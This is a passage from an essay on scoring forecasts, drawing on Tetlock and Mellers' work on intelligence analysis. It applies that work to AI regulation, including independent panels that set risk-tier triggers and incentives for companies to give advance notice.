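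Tetlock and Mellers recommend that agencies first discuss the blame problem with politicians in private, because doing so publicly could start another argument over blame. They would then use the scores to find out which training and management practices improve accuracy. They also want people who disagree to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. In 2011 they admitted that nobody knew how much more accurate the agencies could become. The tournaments that began that year showed that some forecasters are much better than others. US intelligence ran an internal prediction market for about a decade, but it never made scoring a routine part of its work.

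Politicians may not want forecasts to be scored. A probability score treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad if the forecasts were off by the same amount, and few politicians would accept that for a radiological bomb in an American city. But refusing to tolerate any misses means accepting unlimited false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers note that far-sighted politicians might prefer the present system because it spares them from saying openly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed attack.

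One proposal would let leaders choose among scores that weight misses and false alarms differently. This works only if analysts' rewards still depend on a score that weights both errors equally. If an agency counted misses three times as heavily in an analyst's Brier score, an analyst who believed the chance was 30% would get the best expected score by reporting about 56%. Leaders who want more caution can act at a lower probability instead of changing the forecast.

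Scoring has drawbacks too. An agency can improve its average by answering easy questions, so evaluators need to compare forecasters on the same questions. An excellent average can also hide one disastrous mistake. AI companies could build up a record by forecasting test scores, incidents and when models will reach each risk tier, and a regulator could score these forecasts within a year or two. But the companies' forecasts would share many errors, so fifty of them would be weaker evidence than fifty unrelated forecasts.

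### Whether a forecast can be both welcome and binding

In the Bangladesh scheme, the fund had to pay once the river forecast reached the trigger, and everyone involved with the forecast welcomed the money. Combining a binding duty with a welcome forecast was easy because the duty fell on a donor who had already agreed to it and who did not make the forecast.

Restrictions on AI are harder, because the companies that know the most are also the ones that would be restricted. One answer is for companies to give confidential forecasts, with legal protection, to a body like NASA's, and for an independent panel to use them to make the forecast that triggers a restriction. Companies would still have some reason to reassure the panel, but each would have less influence than if its own forecast were the trigger. The panel could also keep a private record of each company's past accuracy and give less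 weight to those that had misled it.

A regulator could also reward advance notice. Suppose a company that might reach a dangerous tier within a year can announce this, but must then start preparing safeguards, which costs it 1 unit. If it reaches the tier after giving notice, it gets a quick review. If it gave no notice, the review takes longer and costs it an extra 5 units. The company gains by giving notice whenever it thinks its chance of reaching the tier is above 20%. A regulator that wanted to hear about a 10% chance could raise the extra cost to 10 units.

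The company's decision would then show whether its private probability was above the cut-off, which is all that an official with a single cut-off needs to know. The forecast would be binding because giving notice starts the work on safeguards, and it would be welcome because it leads to a faster review. A company could still hide that a model had reached the tier, so the regulator would need evaluators inside the company. The regulator would also have to be willing to delay a leading company's best model because the company had failed to give notice. If companies expected the regulator to back down, they would have no reason to give notice.
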